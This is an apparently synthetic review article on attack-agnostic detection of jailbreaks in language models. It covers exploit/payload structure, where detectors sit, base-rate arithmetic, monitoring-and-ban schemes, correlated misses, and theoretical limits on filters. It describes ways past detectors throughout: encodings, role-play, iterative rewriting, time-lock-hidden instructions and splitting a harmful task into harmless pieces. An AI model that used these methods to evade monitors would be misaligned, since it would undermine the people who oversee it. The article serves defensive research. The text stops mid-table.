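# Attack-agnostic jailbreak defences: detecting harmful use of an AI model whatever method produced it

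## Jailbreaks, detectors and the signals a detector can use

An attack-agnostic jailbreak defence is a safeguard that detects harmful use of an AI model regardless of the method used to produce it. The models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and write their replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons, malware or fraud. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Because people keep finding new jailbreaks, several developers also run detectors, which are separate programs that examine the model's input, output or internal computations and can block a reply or alert a person.

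Some detectors recognise jailbreak methods that people have used before. Attack-agnostic detectors look for the harm itself, for odd behaviour by the model, or for input unlike normal use. Their designers hope that people will usually use new methods to cause familiar kinds of harm.

### Refusal training and its gaps

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and it picks up chemistry and programming without distinguishing good uses from bad. It learns to refuse later, when the developer trains it further on chosen examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows, in which people rate the model's replies and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. Too much of this training makes the model refuse harmless questions as well, so developers have to balance robustness against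 over-refusal, as Hong, Wu and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025), a review of 272 papers on prompt security.

None of this reliably removes the underlying ability. Refusal is a learned response, and it works best on inputs that resemble the training examples. Many jailbreaks move the input away from those examples by using an invented scenario, a rare language or an encoding. Developers also keep "helpful-only" models, which they optimise for helpfulness but never for harmlessness. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one to write harmful sample answers to train detectors at the AI company Anthropic.

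Newer models refuse plainly worded harmful requests more often than older ones did, but *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu et al., 2026) found that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. Retraining a large model is also slow and expensive. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) reports that the safety training of deployed models often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas the owner of a small, separate detector can update it every week.

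Piet and colleagues write a malicious prompt as *e* ‖ *p*, an exploit *e* joined end to end with a payload *p*. The exploit is the trick that gets the model to comply, and the payload is the harmful request. This split reflects how people share jailbreaks. Users of one now-defunct website uploaded exploits and voted on them. A typical exploit was a long passage with a blank for the reader's own question. Piet and colleagues collected 76 distinct exploits from the site and filled the blanks from a pool of more than 3,900 payloads.

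Some jailbreaks can't be separated from their payload because they are stories written around a single request. Piet and colleagues removed 1,036 of these from another collection because no other payload would fit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, divides attacks more finely, into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the other 44 (personas, encodings, follow-up messages and the like) only help it get past the model's defences. Even if each attack uses at most one encoding or similar transformation, there are more than 100 million valid combinations. That figure probably overstates the difficulty of detecting known forms, since all the combinations are built from the same 67 parts, which a classifier can learn. But the catalogue leaves out attacks that adapt by repeated trial against a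 live model, and the number of publicly known parts keeps growing.

### Where a detector can look

There are six main places to put a detector.

- The prompt. A check here can stop a request before the model has generated anything, but it has to predict whether the model would comply.
- The reply. Any harm is now on the page. Sharma and colleagues built a classifier that scores the reply at every token, so that the system can cut it off midway.
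- The whole exchange, meaning prompt and reply together. Some replies look innocent until one reads the question. For this reason Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate checks on prompt and reply with a single exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the light of the prompt.
- The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, called a probe, adds almost no cost because the model has computed them anyway.
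- The history of an account, where a run of individually mild requests can add up to something worrying.
- Overall traffic, in which a pattern may appear across many accounts and in no single one.

A detector has more places to look for signals when the model works as an agent, because an agent also plans, keeps notes in a memory and operates software tools. Mia and colleagues found that a filter can make the final reply safe while the plan, the memory or a tool call remains unsafe. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's written reasoning too.

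### Four signals

Detectors that examine the same place can look for different signals. The simplest signal is the form of a known attack, such as a phrase from a popular template or a string of characters that only an automated search would produce. A detector built on this signal is attack-specific. It can be fast and accurate on familiar attacks, but it has little evidence to use when an attack takes a new form.

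A detector can instead judge content. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The rules describe subject matter, so they apply however a user phrases the request.

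A detector can also use the model's behaviour as a signal. Piet and colleagues designed a procedure they call active monitoring, which begins only when the model has given a harmful reply. A language model then separates the suspected exploit from its payload. The system replaces the payload with ten other harmful requests in turn, each for a different type of harm, and counts how many types appear in the ten replies. If it finds five or more, it flags a jailbreak. Counting types keeps the system from flagging a long story written around one request. Given such a story, the model tends to ignore the substituted payload and return to the original subject, so all ten replies show the same type of harm and the score stays at one. The procedure therefore tests whether the text gets the model to comply with harmful requests in general, however the text is worded.

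The remaining signal is how far an input departs from normal. An anomaly detector learns from normal inputs and flags any input whose measured distance from them exceeds a threshold set by the detector's owner. It needs no examples of attacks and no definition of harm, but it assumes that harmful inputs are unusual and that unusual inputs are harmful. Either assumption can be wrong, since a dangerous question in fluent English can look ordinary and a harmless one in a rare dialect may look unusual.

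Content, behaviour and departure from normal count as attack-agnostic signals because none of them is defined by the form of the attack. In practice, detectors that use these signals can still depend on examples of known attacks. Sharma and colleagues judge content by written rules, but they also add known jailbreaking techniques to their training data. Active monitoring needs no labelled training set, but the language model that separates exploit from payload works from a few handmade examples of jailbreaks. Reading the reply also helps little if the detector relies on its style. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that word-based detectors of harmful replies relied heavily on instructional, "how-to" phrasing and much less on harmful intent. "Attack-agnostic" is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, and a reasonable measure is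 how far the detection rate drops on types of attack absent from the training data.

### Harmful or harmless, plain or disguised

It is easy to confuse whether a request is harmful with whether someone has disguised it. A request can be harmful, disguised, both or neither.

| | Plain wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A direct request for help in secretly tracking a person. A judge of content should flag it. A detector of attack forms has nothing to match. | The same request inside a jailbreak template. A detector of attack forms should flag it if the template is familiar, a judge of content if the disguise does not hide the subject. |
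| Harmless request | A question about first aid for a snake bite. No detector should flag it. | The snake-bite question inside a jailbreak template. A detector of attack forms flags it, a judge of content lets it pass, and people disagree about which is right. |

A harmless request in a jailbreak template is the hard case. The sender may be testing an exploit before using it for a harmful request, or may have copied a role-play prompt from a forum without much thought. A company that only wants to stop harmful answers has no reason to block the reply, since advice on snake bites hurts nobody. A company that wants early warning of new exploits would want the request flagged. Whether the flag counts as an error therefore depends on the company's policy, and so does any published error rate that includes such requests.

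*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents a benchmark based on this grid, with an added "borderline" level between harmless and harmful. The overall score excludes harmless questions in a jailbreak wrapper because the wrapper makes them ambiguous. The benchmark *BELLS-O* (2026) tests content moderation and jailbreak detection separately.

### Error rates when harm is rare

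Computer security has had a similar division for decades. Intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks and machines for break-ins, mainly use signatures or anomalies. A signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat, such as the file name of a malicious email attachment. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), rates signatures as very effective against known threats and largely ineffective against unknown ones. Anomaly detection compares activity with a profile of normal behaviour. It can detect unknown threats, but it often raises false alarms when harmless users do something unusual, and analysts may struggle to work out what caused an alert. A classifier that judges content fits neither category well. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, defined signature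 detection broadly, as deciding in advance what behaviour is undesirable, and that definition covers a classifier with written rules about chemical weapons. But like an anomaly detector, the classifier can also flag a kind of attack nobody has recorded.

Whatever the signal, the same arithmetic governs how useful the flags are. The detection rate *D* is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate *F* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. Precision also depends on the base rate *b*, the share of all cases that are harmful:

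precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 95 out of roughly 1,095, or about 9%.

Improving the detection rate hardly raises precision. Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful exchanges, precision would still be about 9%. If its false positive rate fell tenfold, to 0.01%, precision would rise to nearly half. Axelsson made the same point about a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even with a perfect detection rate, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Citing studies of operators in power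 stations and paper mills, Axelsson argued that most people no longer trust an alarm that is wrong half the time.

Test sets can hide the problem because attacks make up a much larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. The dataset of Piet and colleagues holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, so about one prompt in six is an attack. On this dataset, a detector with the rates from the worked example would have a precision above 99%. Piet and colleagues point out that harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in real use, and they measure detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

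How much a precision of 9% matters depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag closed an account, about 1,000 innocent people would lose theirs for every million exchanges (assuming one flag each), which no company could defend. If a flag only blocks one reply, it irritates those 1,000 users, which some developers might accept when the harm to be prevented is a chemical weapon. A flag can also trigger a closer look, as in a cascade, where a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one that needs more. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first detector passed on about 10% of all traffic. Refusing that much traffic would be intolerable, but users noticed nothing unless the second detector agreed.

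### What counts as a universal jailbreak

The detector in the worked example also misses five harmful exchanges. These may do little damage if the answers go to five different people, but they are more serious if one person gets all five through an exploit that works every time. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur seeking to make chemical or biological weapons needs detailed help with many separate steps and cannot check whether the answers are right, and so gains most from an attack that works reliably across all the steps. Researchers who study safeguards therefore pay special attention to universal jailbreaks, which are single attack strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain.

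Papers differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain. When they paid outsiders to look for one, it had to draw answers to all ten questions, at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues require only a simple majority of the target questions, but their headline result concerns attacks that draw answers to all eight, at a level of detail comparable to an unguarded model. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. Piet and colleagues mean an exploit that works with any payload, and in active monitoring, five types of harm out of ten are sufficient evidence of one.

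These differences can change a result. An attack that got good answers to seven questions out of eight would count as universal under a majority or three-quarters rule, but not under a rule that required all eight. A developer's report of "no universal jailbreaks" is therefore weaker evidence of safety if an attack had to succeed on every question to count as universal than if it needed only a bare majority.

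## Theoretical arguments for and against judging the harm

The case for attack-agnostic detection rests on an asymmetry. People can ask for harmful help in endlessly many ways, but the kinds of help worth asking for are far fewer. As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can keep inventing tricks that get a model to comply.
2. What attackers want from the model is limited, and a developer can describe it in advance.
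3. An attack pays only if the harmful content appears somewhere the attacker can use it, and so somewhere a detector could look.
4. A detector that looks for the harm can therefore catch kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, while a detector that looks for tricks has to catch up with each new one.

Judging the harm also makes the attacker's task harder. An attacker can get past a detector of attack forms with new wording that works on the model. To get past a judge of content, the attacker needs wording that also hides the subject from the judge and still produces a usable answer. Wording obscure enough to hide the subject may also prevent the model from understanding the request.

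### How well the premises hold

The claim that jailbreak tricks are open-ended is the easiest to accept. FAR.AI's catalogue of known jailbreak parts already allows more than 100 million combinations, and there is a theoretical reason to expect more. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proof that if a model has any chance of producing a kind of bad output, some prompt can push its behaviour as far as one likes in that direction. The proof doesn't show how hard such a prompt is to find. Many people copy published exploits instead of inventing their own, so a detector of known forms can still catch many attacks.

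What attackers want is more limited in some domains than in others. A developer can write a fairly complete list of what someone making a chemical weapon would need to ask, but nobody can write such a list for harm in general. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that "aligning" a model with human values has a clear meaning, since "human values seem to be a moving target".

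A detector built on a poor definition of harm can score well on a benchmark but work badly in practice. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) points out that a filter can "solve" a benchmark just by blocking every reply that the benchmark's automatic test counts as unsafe. A filter using one such definition rejected 64.3% of a model's answers on an ordinary reading-comprehension test, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

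Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a related difficulty in testing safeguards. If there are many routes to a harm, it is hard to write a set of test requests that represents them all. They suggest testing requests that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work, reasoning that an attacker who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

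The best direct support for the idea that harm must show somewhere comes from *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), which tested jailbreaks against complete systems, with filters on both the prompt and the reply. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. This is a generous standard, because a developer who ran all the filters would also get all their false alarms. The techniques were also attacks on the model's refusal training, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who have the filters in mind. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports as its main finding that a jailbreak need not make the model's answer worse.

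Harmful help must also be hard to get elsewhere, or the attacker has no reason to use a jailbreak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines "misuse uplift" as the advantage that a strong, guarded model gives an attacker over a weaker model that refuses nothing. Uplift is large only on difficult tasks. A useful answer to a difficult question is often long and specific, which should make it easier to recognise. However, the paper is about attackers who avoid asking the difficult question and use the strong model only for tasks that look innocuous, so the harm may never appear in any single exchange.

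### Catching a user instead of a query

Any judge of content will miss some harmful requests. How many misses a company can tolerate depends on what each one lets the attacker do. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in 2024 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that a company selling access to a powerful model could prevent the worst misuse without making any single model robust, meaning able to keep working when someone tries hard to make it fail.

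Their main example is biological weapons. They assume that a small group without top experts would need many hours of advice, and therefore at least hundreds of queries. The company needs to catch only one of these queries, then ban the user and call the authorities.

If a monitor catches each harmful query with probability *p*, independently of the others, it catches at least one out of *n* queries with probability

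1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a monitor catches each harmful query with probability *p* = 5%, its chance of catching an attacker at least once in *n* = 100 such queries is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

This calculation is part of a larger plan, in which the company removes biology from its main model's training data and offers a second model that includes it, at perhaps five times the price. Customers show a passport or similar identification to use the second model. Several monitors built in different ways score each query and reply, and experts read the most suspicious ones, perhaps 0.1% or 1%. Anyone the experts find seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak permanently loses access. To test the system, red teams of biologists and language-model specialists try to get about 50 varied harmful queries through without a high chance of being caught.

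Small probabilities of error also add up for innocent experts who send many queries. If the false positive rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, a biologist who sends 1,000 harmless queries has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, so a flag alone can't justify a ban.

### What the 99.4% depends on

The calculation assumes the attacker must make many queries. In a footnote to Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that a model might instead help through a few very good answers, so that between 1 and 30 queries would be dangerous. They think this probably wouldn't help much with a biological weapon, but accept that people who disagree may disagree about the whole plan. The same monitor catches 79% of attackers at 30 queries and 5% at one query. The assumption may also weaken as models improve, since a model better than any human expert could do more of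 the work in each reply.

Cybercrime is easier in this respect. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model does most of its damage by making their labour cheaper. Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimate that damages might stay under $100 million if no more than about 100,000 criminal queries get through, which leaves far more room for missed queries. But hackers would use the company's main model, where identity checks may be impractical.

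Bans also have to be hard to evade. With *p* = 5%, an attacker can expect to be caught about five times in 100 queries, which is only a nuisance if opening a new account takes ten minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure a ban by the time it adds to an attack. In their proposed test, one red team attacks the safeguards without losing accounts, while a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The developer then adds that time to the first team's results for every ban that team would have received.

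If the system blocks a suspicious reply at once, the attacker sees that the attempt failed and can try something else. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore want users who fail to fool the monitors to find out only when they are banned. They allow for blocking as an extra measure and accept this drawback. A company that wants both to block immediately and to give attackers few chances to experiment has to compromise.

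Even if everything works, the 99.4% figure applies to a single attacker, so about one in 200 attackers would be expected to get through. Greenblatt and Shlegeris answer this objection with a rule that the company must shut down the service or make the monitoring substantially more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to make weapons with its model. This rule is sensible if the failures come one at a time.

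### When the misses go together

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold. A monitor that misses one query is usually more likely to miss the next, because the same person is using the same exploit. Suppose 30% of attackers have a method the monitor never detects, and the monitor still has a 5% chance of catching each query from the others. The share of attackers caught then falls from 99.4% to about 70% (0.7 × 99.4%).

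| Harmful queries needed | Caught if every query has a 5% chance of detection | Caught if 30% of attackers are never detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% |
| 30 | 79% | 55% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 70% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 70% |

Beyond a certain point, more queries no longer help, and a better monitor helps only if it is better at detecting the hidden method. Raising *p* from 5% to 50% for the other attackers would increase the figure for 100 queries only from 69.6% to 70%.

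An average detection rate can hide differences between attackers. Suppose the monitor never detects 30% of attackers and detects about 7.1% of the queries from the rest. Its average detection rate is still 5%, but it catches only 70% of attackers who make 100 queries. In the extreme case, it also averages 5% if it detects every query from 5% of attackers and misses the other 95% entirely. An attacker's chance of evading detection over *n* queries, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is a convex function of *p*, so for a given average, any variation between attackers lowers the share caught. Evaluations of such monitors should therefore report results for each attacker or exploit.

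Greenblatt and Shlegeris try to reduce the correlation by making the monitors different from one another. Some would use a different underlying model, some would receive only the prompt or only the reply, and some would receive a paraphrase or a text with random parts missing. An exploit that gets past one monitor may then fail against another. However, a monitor with less information does its ordinary job less well. It is also unclear how different the monitors would be in practice, since language models are trained on much the same text.

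Clymer and colleagues ask what happens if the safeguards fail completely. They estimate the yearly risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the probability that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) by adding time. If an attacker without safeguards in the way could make *Q* useful requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and with safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the time spent on getting past them. Some attackers give up before they finish.

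In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available and *E*(*r*) drops to zero. Risk then takes three months to cross the threshold that Clymer and colleagues set, because a novice's attempt takes a long time even with a fully cooperative model. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would do so before risk crosses the threshold.

The three months come from example numbers in what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model, so they are weak evidence that correlated failure is survivable. The simulation also assumes that the new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. If news of a working jailbreak attracted people who would not otherwise have tried, the developer would have less time. The developer also has to find out about the jailbreak, so the plan includes rewards for reporting jailbreaks and money for buying them on black markets.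 Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

### O'Gara's case for robustness

The Redwood Research proposal began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that research on robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse. O'Gara reasoned that models might soon give real help with biological weapons, that existing models did not refuse reliably, and that a decade of work on the problem had made slow progress. O'Gara thought monitoring did not avoid the problem, because the monitors were themselves models that an attacker could fool, and cited a study in which ten published detection methods all failed against new attacks.

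When Greenblatt set out the plan with bans and human experts, O'Gara liked it but pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors to choose what the experts would read. Without them, people would have to read everything. For a subscriber with a $20 subscription who sent 300 queries a month, O'Gara estimated that spending 15 seconds reading each one would cost $6.25 a month at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour. For a service with as much traffic as Google Search, the estimate was about $30 billion a year.

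Greenblatt replied that people would need to read only between 0.01% and 1% of queries. At O'Gara's price of about a cent per query, reading 0.1% of Google's traffic would cost about $30 million, although a careful audit by a biologist would cost far more per query. O'Gara had also noted that attacks often beat detectors in 50% or even 100% of attempts. Greenblatt suspected that those attackers could keep trying against the detector. Greenblatt added that a red team with realistic resources could disprove the plan by showing that no countermeasure worked.

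O'Gara confirmed this about the attacks in question, but said that others had done about as well against models with several layers of defence. O'Gara thought bans would probably help a lot, though nobody had tested them, and accepted that monitors of the time could probably catch 5% of harmful queries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. O'Gara still worried that attacks on models that accept images, which were much stronger than text-only attacks, might one day beat monitors more than 95% of the time, pushing the detection rate below the 5% in the example. Greenblatt thought this manageable for biology, since one of the monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's reply.

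By the end they disagreed less than it first seemed, since both expected monitoring to help and thought that more robust monitors would make it cheaper and more effective. The correlated case suggests that O'Gara's point matters more once exploits circulate. A monitor that is weak on average can still do its job, but not if it has a large, stable blind spot and attackers share ways to exploit it. Robustness research exists in large part to find and close such blind spots.

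### Detecting tampering and classifying correctly

Some researchers have tried to prove how far detection can go in principle. An early result concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting these inputs and refusing to label them is not much easier than building a classifier that labels them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because such classifiers are hard to build and detection looked easier.

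A classifier is robust at distance ε if it correctly labels every version of an image within ε of the original. A detector is robust at distance ε if it correctly labels the original and either correctly labels or rejects every other version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn a detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2.

Suppose an attacker has altered an image *x* to produce *x*₁, which lies within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts *x*₁, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects *x*₁, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of *x*₁ for one that the detector accepts, *x*₂. There must be at least one, because *x* is among them. The distance from *x* to *x*₂ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the detector's label for *x*₂ must be right. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can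 correct half as many.

The search would take far too long to run in a practical classifier. But the classifier would need no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim to have a very good detector should therefore meet as much doubt as a claim to have a very good classifier. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's claimed 75% accuracy on small colour photographs implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier managed 30%. Most of the 14 teams had not tested their detectors with adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

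The theorem doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because it needs a suitable measure of distance. The proof uses the triangle inequality (going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly) and assumes that everything within ε of the original should get the same label. Tramèr notes that the proof already fails for attacks that change one patch of an image, since the usual measure of patch size violates the inequality. For text, the number of changed characters is a proper distance. But a jailbreak can keep the request and replace all the words around it, or translate the whole prompt into another language, while changing a single word can make a harmful request harmless. No accepted measure puts all the disguised versions of a request close together and everything innocent far away.

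A judge of content also already does what Tramèr would call classification, since it sorts exchanges by what they contain and does not need to detect tampering. Tramèr's result is more of a problem for anomaly detectors, at least where their designers hope that spotting a strange input will be easier than understanding it.

### Programs that no filter can fully judge

Glukhov and colleagues use the theory of computation to argue that filtering text by its meaning, as most filters of interest do, can't work in general. They describe a filter as a function that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with permitted text, such as a refusal.

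Part of their argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Language models write programs and accept them as input, so no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. They add that judging programs is hard in practice too, as decades of malware detection have shown. But the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A real filter can block code it doesn't understand, or all code on certain subjects, though it will sometimes block harmless work.

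*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) develops this argument for guards on a model's output. For some policies, if the model can produce any possible text, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Using a language model as the guard doesn't avoid these errors. But they could affect a vanishingly small share of what people ask in practice, and the proof doesn't estimate that share. The paper states, "None of this shows that guardrails are ineffective."

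### Harm that the filter cannot read

Another result from Glukhov and colleagues holds for texts of limited length, so it applies to finite computers too. A harmful text remains harmful after encryption if the reader can decrypt it. Suppose that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the user can reverse the code, and that the filter has access only to the model's output. Then any innocent-looking output stands for a forbidden text in some code. A filter that must block everything that could be harmful to some reader therefore has to block every output. If it permits one output, consistency requires it to permit them all.

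The proof requires a filter to block any output that could be harmful, but a real detector can judge how likely the harm is. A recipe for soup could in principle be a coded recipe for nerve gas, but it almost never is. The filter in the proof also examines only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply to methods that examine inputs and outputs together, and that they did not consider methods that use a model's internal representations. The model has to learn the code, usually from the prompt, where an exchange classifier can detect the instruction. A developer can also block exchanges in codes that the classifier can't read, although this would also block people with innocent reasons for using them.

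The cryptography paper *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), later removed the need for the user and the model to share a secret. Its main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

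The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In outline, an attacker hides the harmful instruction in such a puzzle, within a prompt that has the same statistical pattern as an innocent one. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and act on the instruction, but a filter that has to finish much sooner can't tell that the prompt contains a puzzle.

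The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept. It also needs a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this may seem contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in real systems. Their example is a flaw in the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that had looked like a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. The revised version adds that an outside filter ought to work whatever model it guards, so a single counterexample is enough. That is fair if the filter's owner knows nothing about the model, but a developer guarding its own model knows a lot about it and can test whether it behaves this way.

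Ball and colleagues say that the gap in computing power between the model and the filter usually takes the form of *t* steps for the model against *t*^ε for the filter, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a puzzle that takes the model a trillion steps would be certain to defeat only filters limited to about a million steps. A judge with a tenth of the model's computing power is therefore not clearly weak enough for the theorem to apply. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety must receive at least as many resources as capability goes further than the proof.

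The gap exists in practice because companies want filters to be fast and cheap. Quanta Magazine reports on a follow-up study in which it mattered for several commercial chatbots. Some small filters also perform poorly against attacks that use no cryptography. When Ball and colleagues tested two of them on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 2 missed 34% and Google's ShieldGemma missed 79%.

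Ball and colleagues object to using a filter as powerful as the model, because the developer could then use the filter in place of the model, and would in any case have to explain why the filter was trustworthy. This objection seems hasty, because a filter that judges harm has a narrower job than the model it monitors, and a developer can train it for that job alone, without making it helpful to users.

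The theorem about prompts does not apply to a detector that reads the reply, because the model has by then unlocked the prompt and its answer may be in plain language. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that measuring harm takes more computation than the filter can perform, as if only the passage of time in the real world could reveal whether an output was dangerous. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They say output filters are trivial to construct where harm is easy to judge.

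Instructions for making a weapon mostly fall on the easy side of that line, at least for a judge with the relevant knowledge. This is a strong reason to examine replies as well as prompts, and to expect more from detectors of chemical and biological weapons work than from detectors of manipulation or unfair advice. The theorems also cover only filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, which a probe has. No theorem guarantees that a probe could recognise a harmful instruction once the model had unlocked it, so experiments would have to test this.

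### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues' last argument is that a person can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful, a method they call "mosaic prompts". This requires no cryptography or unusual model. Their example is a malicious program whose individual functions all have legitimate uses. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the harm, however accurate it is, because each conversation is harmless on its own. In the extreme case, an output filter that permits even two different replies can in principle let through any text, one small piece at a time.

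The more the attacker has to know already, the less this attack helps. A model that recites the alphabet supplies every letter of any text, but only someone who knows the text could put the letters in order. At the other extreme, the model supplies whole components and the attacker only has to join them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. The amateur described by Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether an answer about chemistry is right, and so would struggle to divide a weapons project into harmless pieces. A competent programmer could do far more with the parts of a malicious program. An agent might also assemble the parts, and the attacker would then need less knowledge.

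This theoretical limit constrains real detectors more directly than the others. It applies to exchange classifiers too, since the prompt is as harmless as the reply. Splitting a task forces the attacker to send more queries, which would normally mean more chances of being caught, but the purpose of splitting is to bring *p*, the chance of detecting each query, close to zero. If *p* is 0.01%, a monitor has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 queries.

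Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed a similar approach a year later. A monitor with access to an account's earlier queries could detect that the pieces fit together. But it would have to distinguish an attacker's collection of innocent requests from a student's or an engineer's, and an attacker could spread the pieces across several accounts to avoid detection.

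## Experiments comparing detectors of attack patterns with judges of content

If harmful content is easier to describe in advance than the methods people use to obtain it, a judge of content should keep working when those methods change, while a detector of attack patterns should start to miss new attacks. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 mostly support this, but they also show that a detector of attack patterns can be very accurate on jailbreaks that people copy from one another, and that a developer can sometimes keep such a detector up to date with little work.

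### The BELLS benchmark

BELLS is the most direct comparison. Mariaccia and colleagues, some of them at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, ran it in January and February 2025. They tested five detection products and six general models on 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful prompts covered 11 categories, such as fraud, hacking and weapons of mass destruction, with 30 prompts in each.

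More than 5,000 further prompts disguised these requests with three families of attack. Syntactic attacks change how the text is written, for example by encoding it. Narrative attacks put the request inside a story or role-play. In generative attacks, a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model answers.

The general models got a one-line instruction to print 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was harmless, with no list of harms or examples of jailbreaks.

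The main table in the BELLS paper seems to have its two detection columns the wrong way round, because the figures under "adversarial" closely match the separate results for plain prompts. With the columns corrected, these are the shares of prompts that some of the systems flagged:

| System | Type | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
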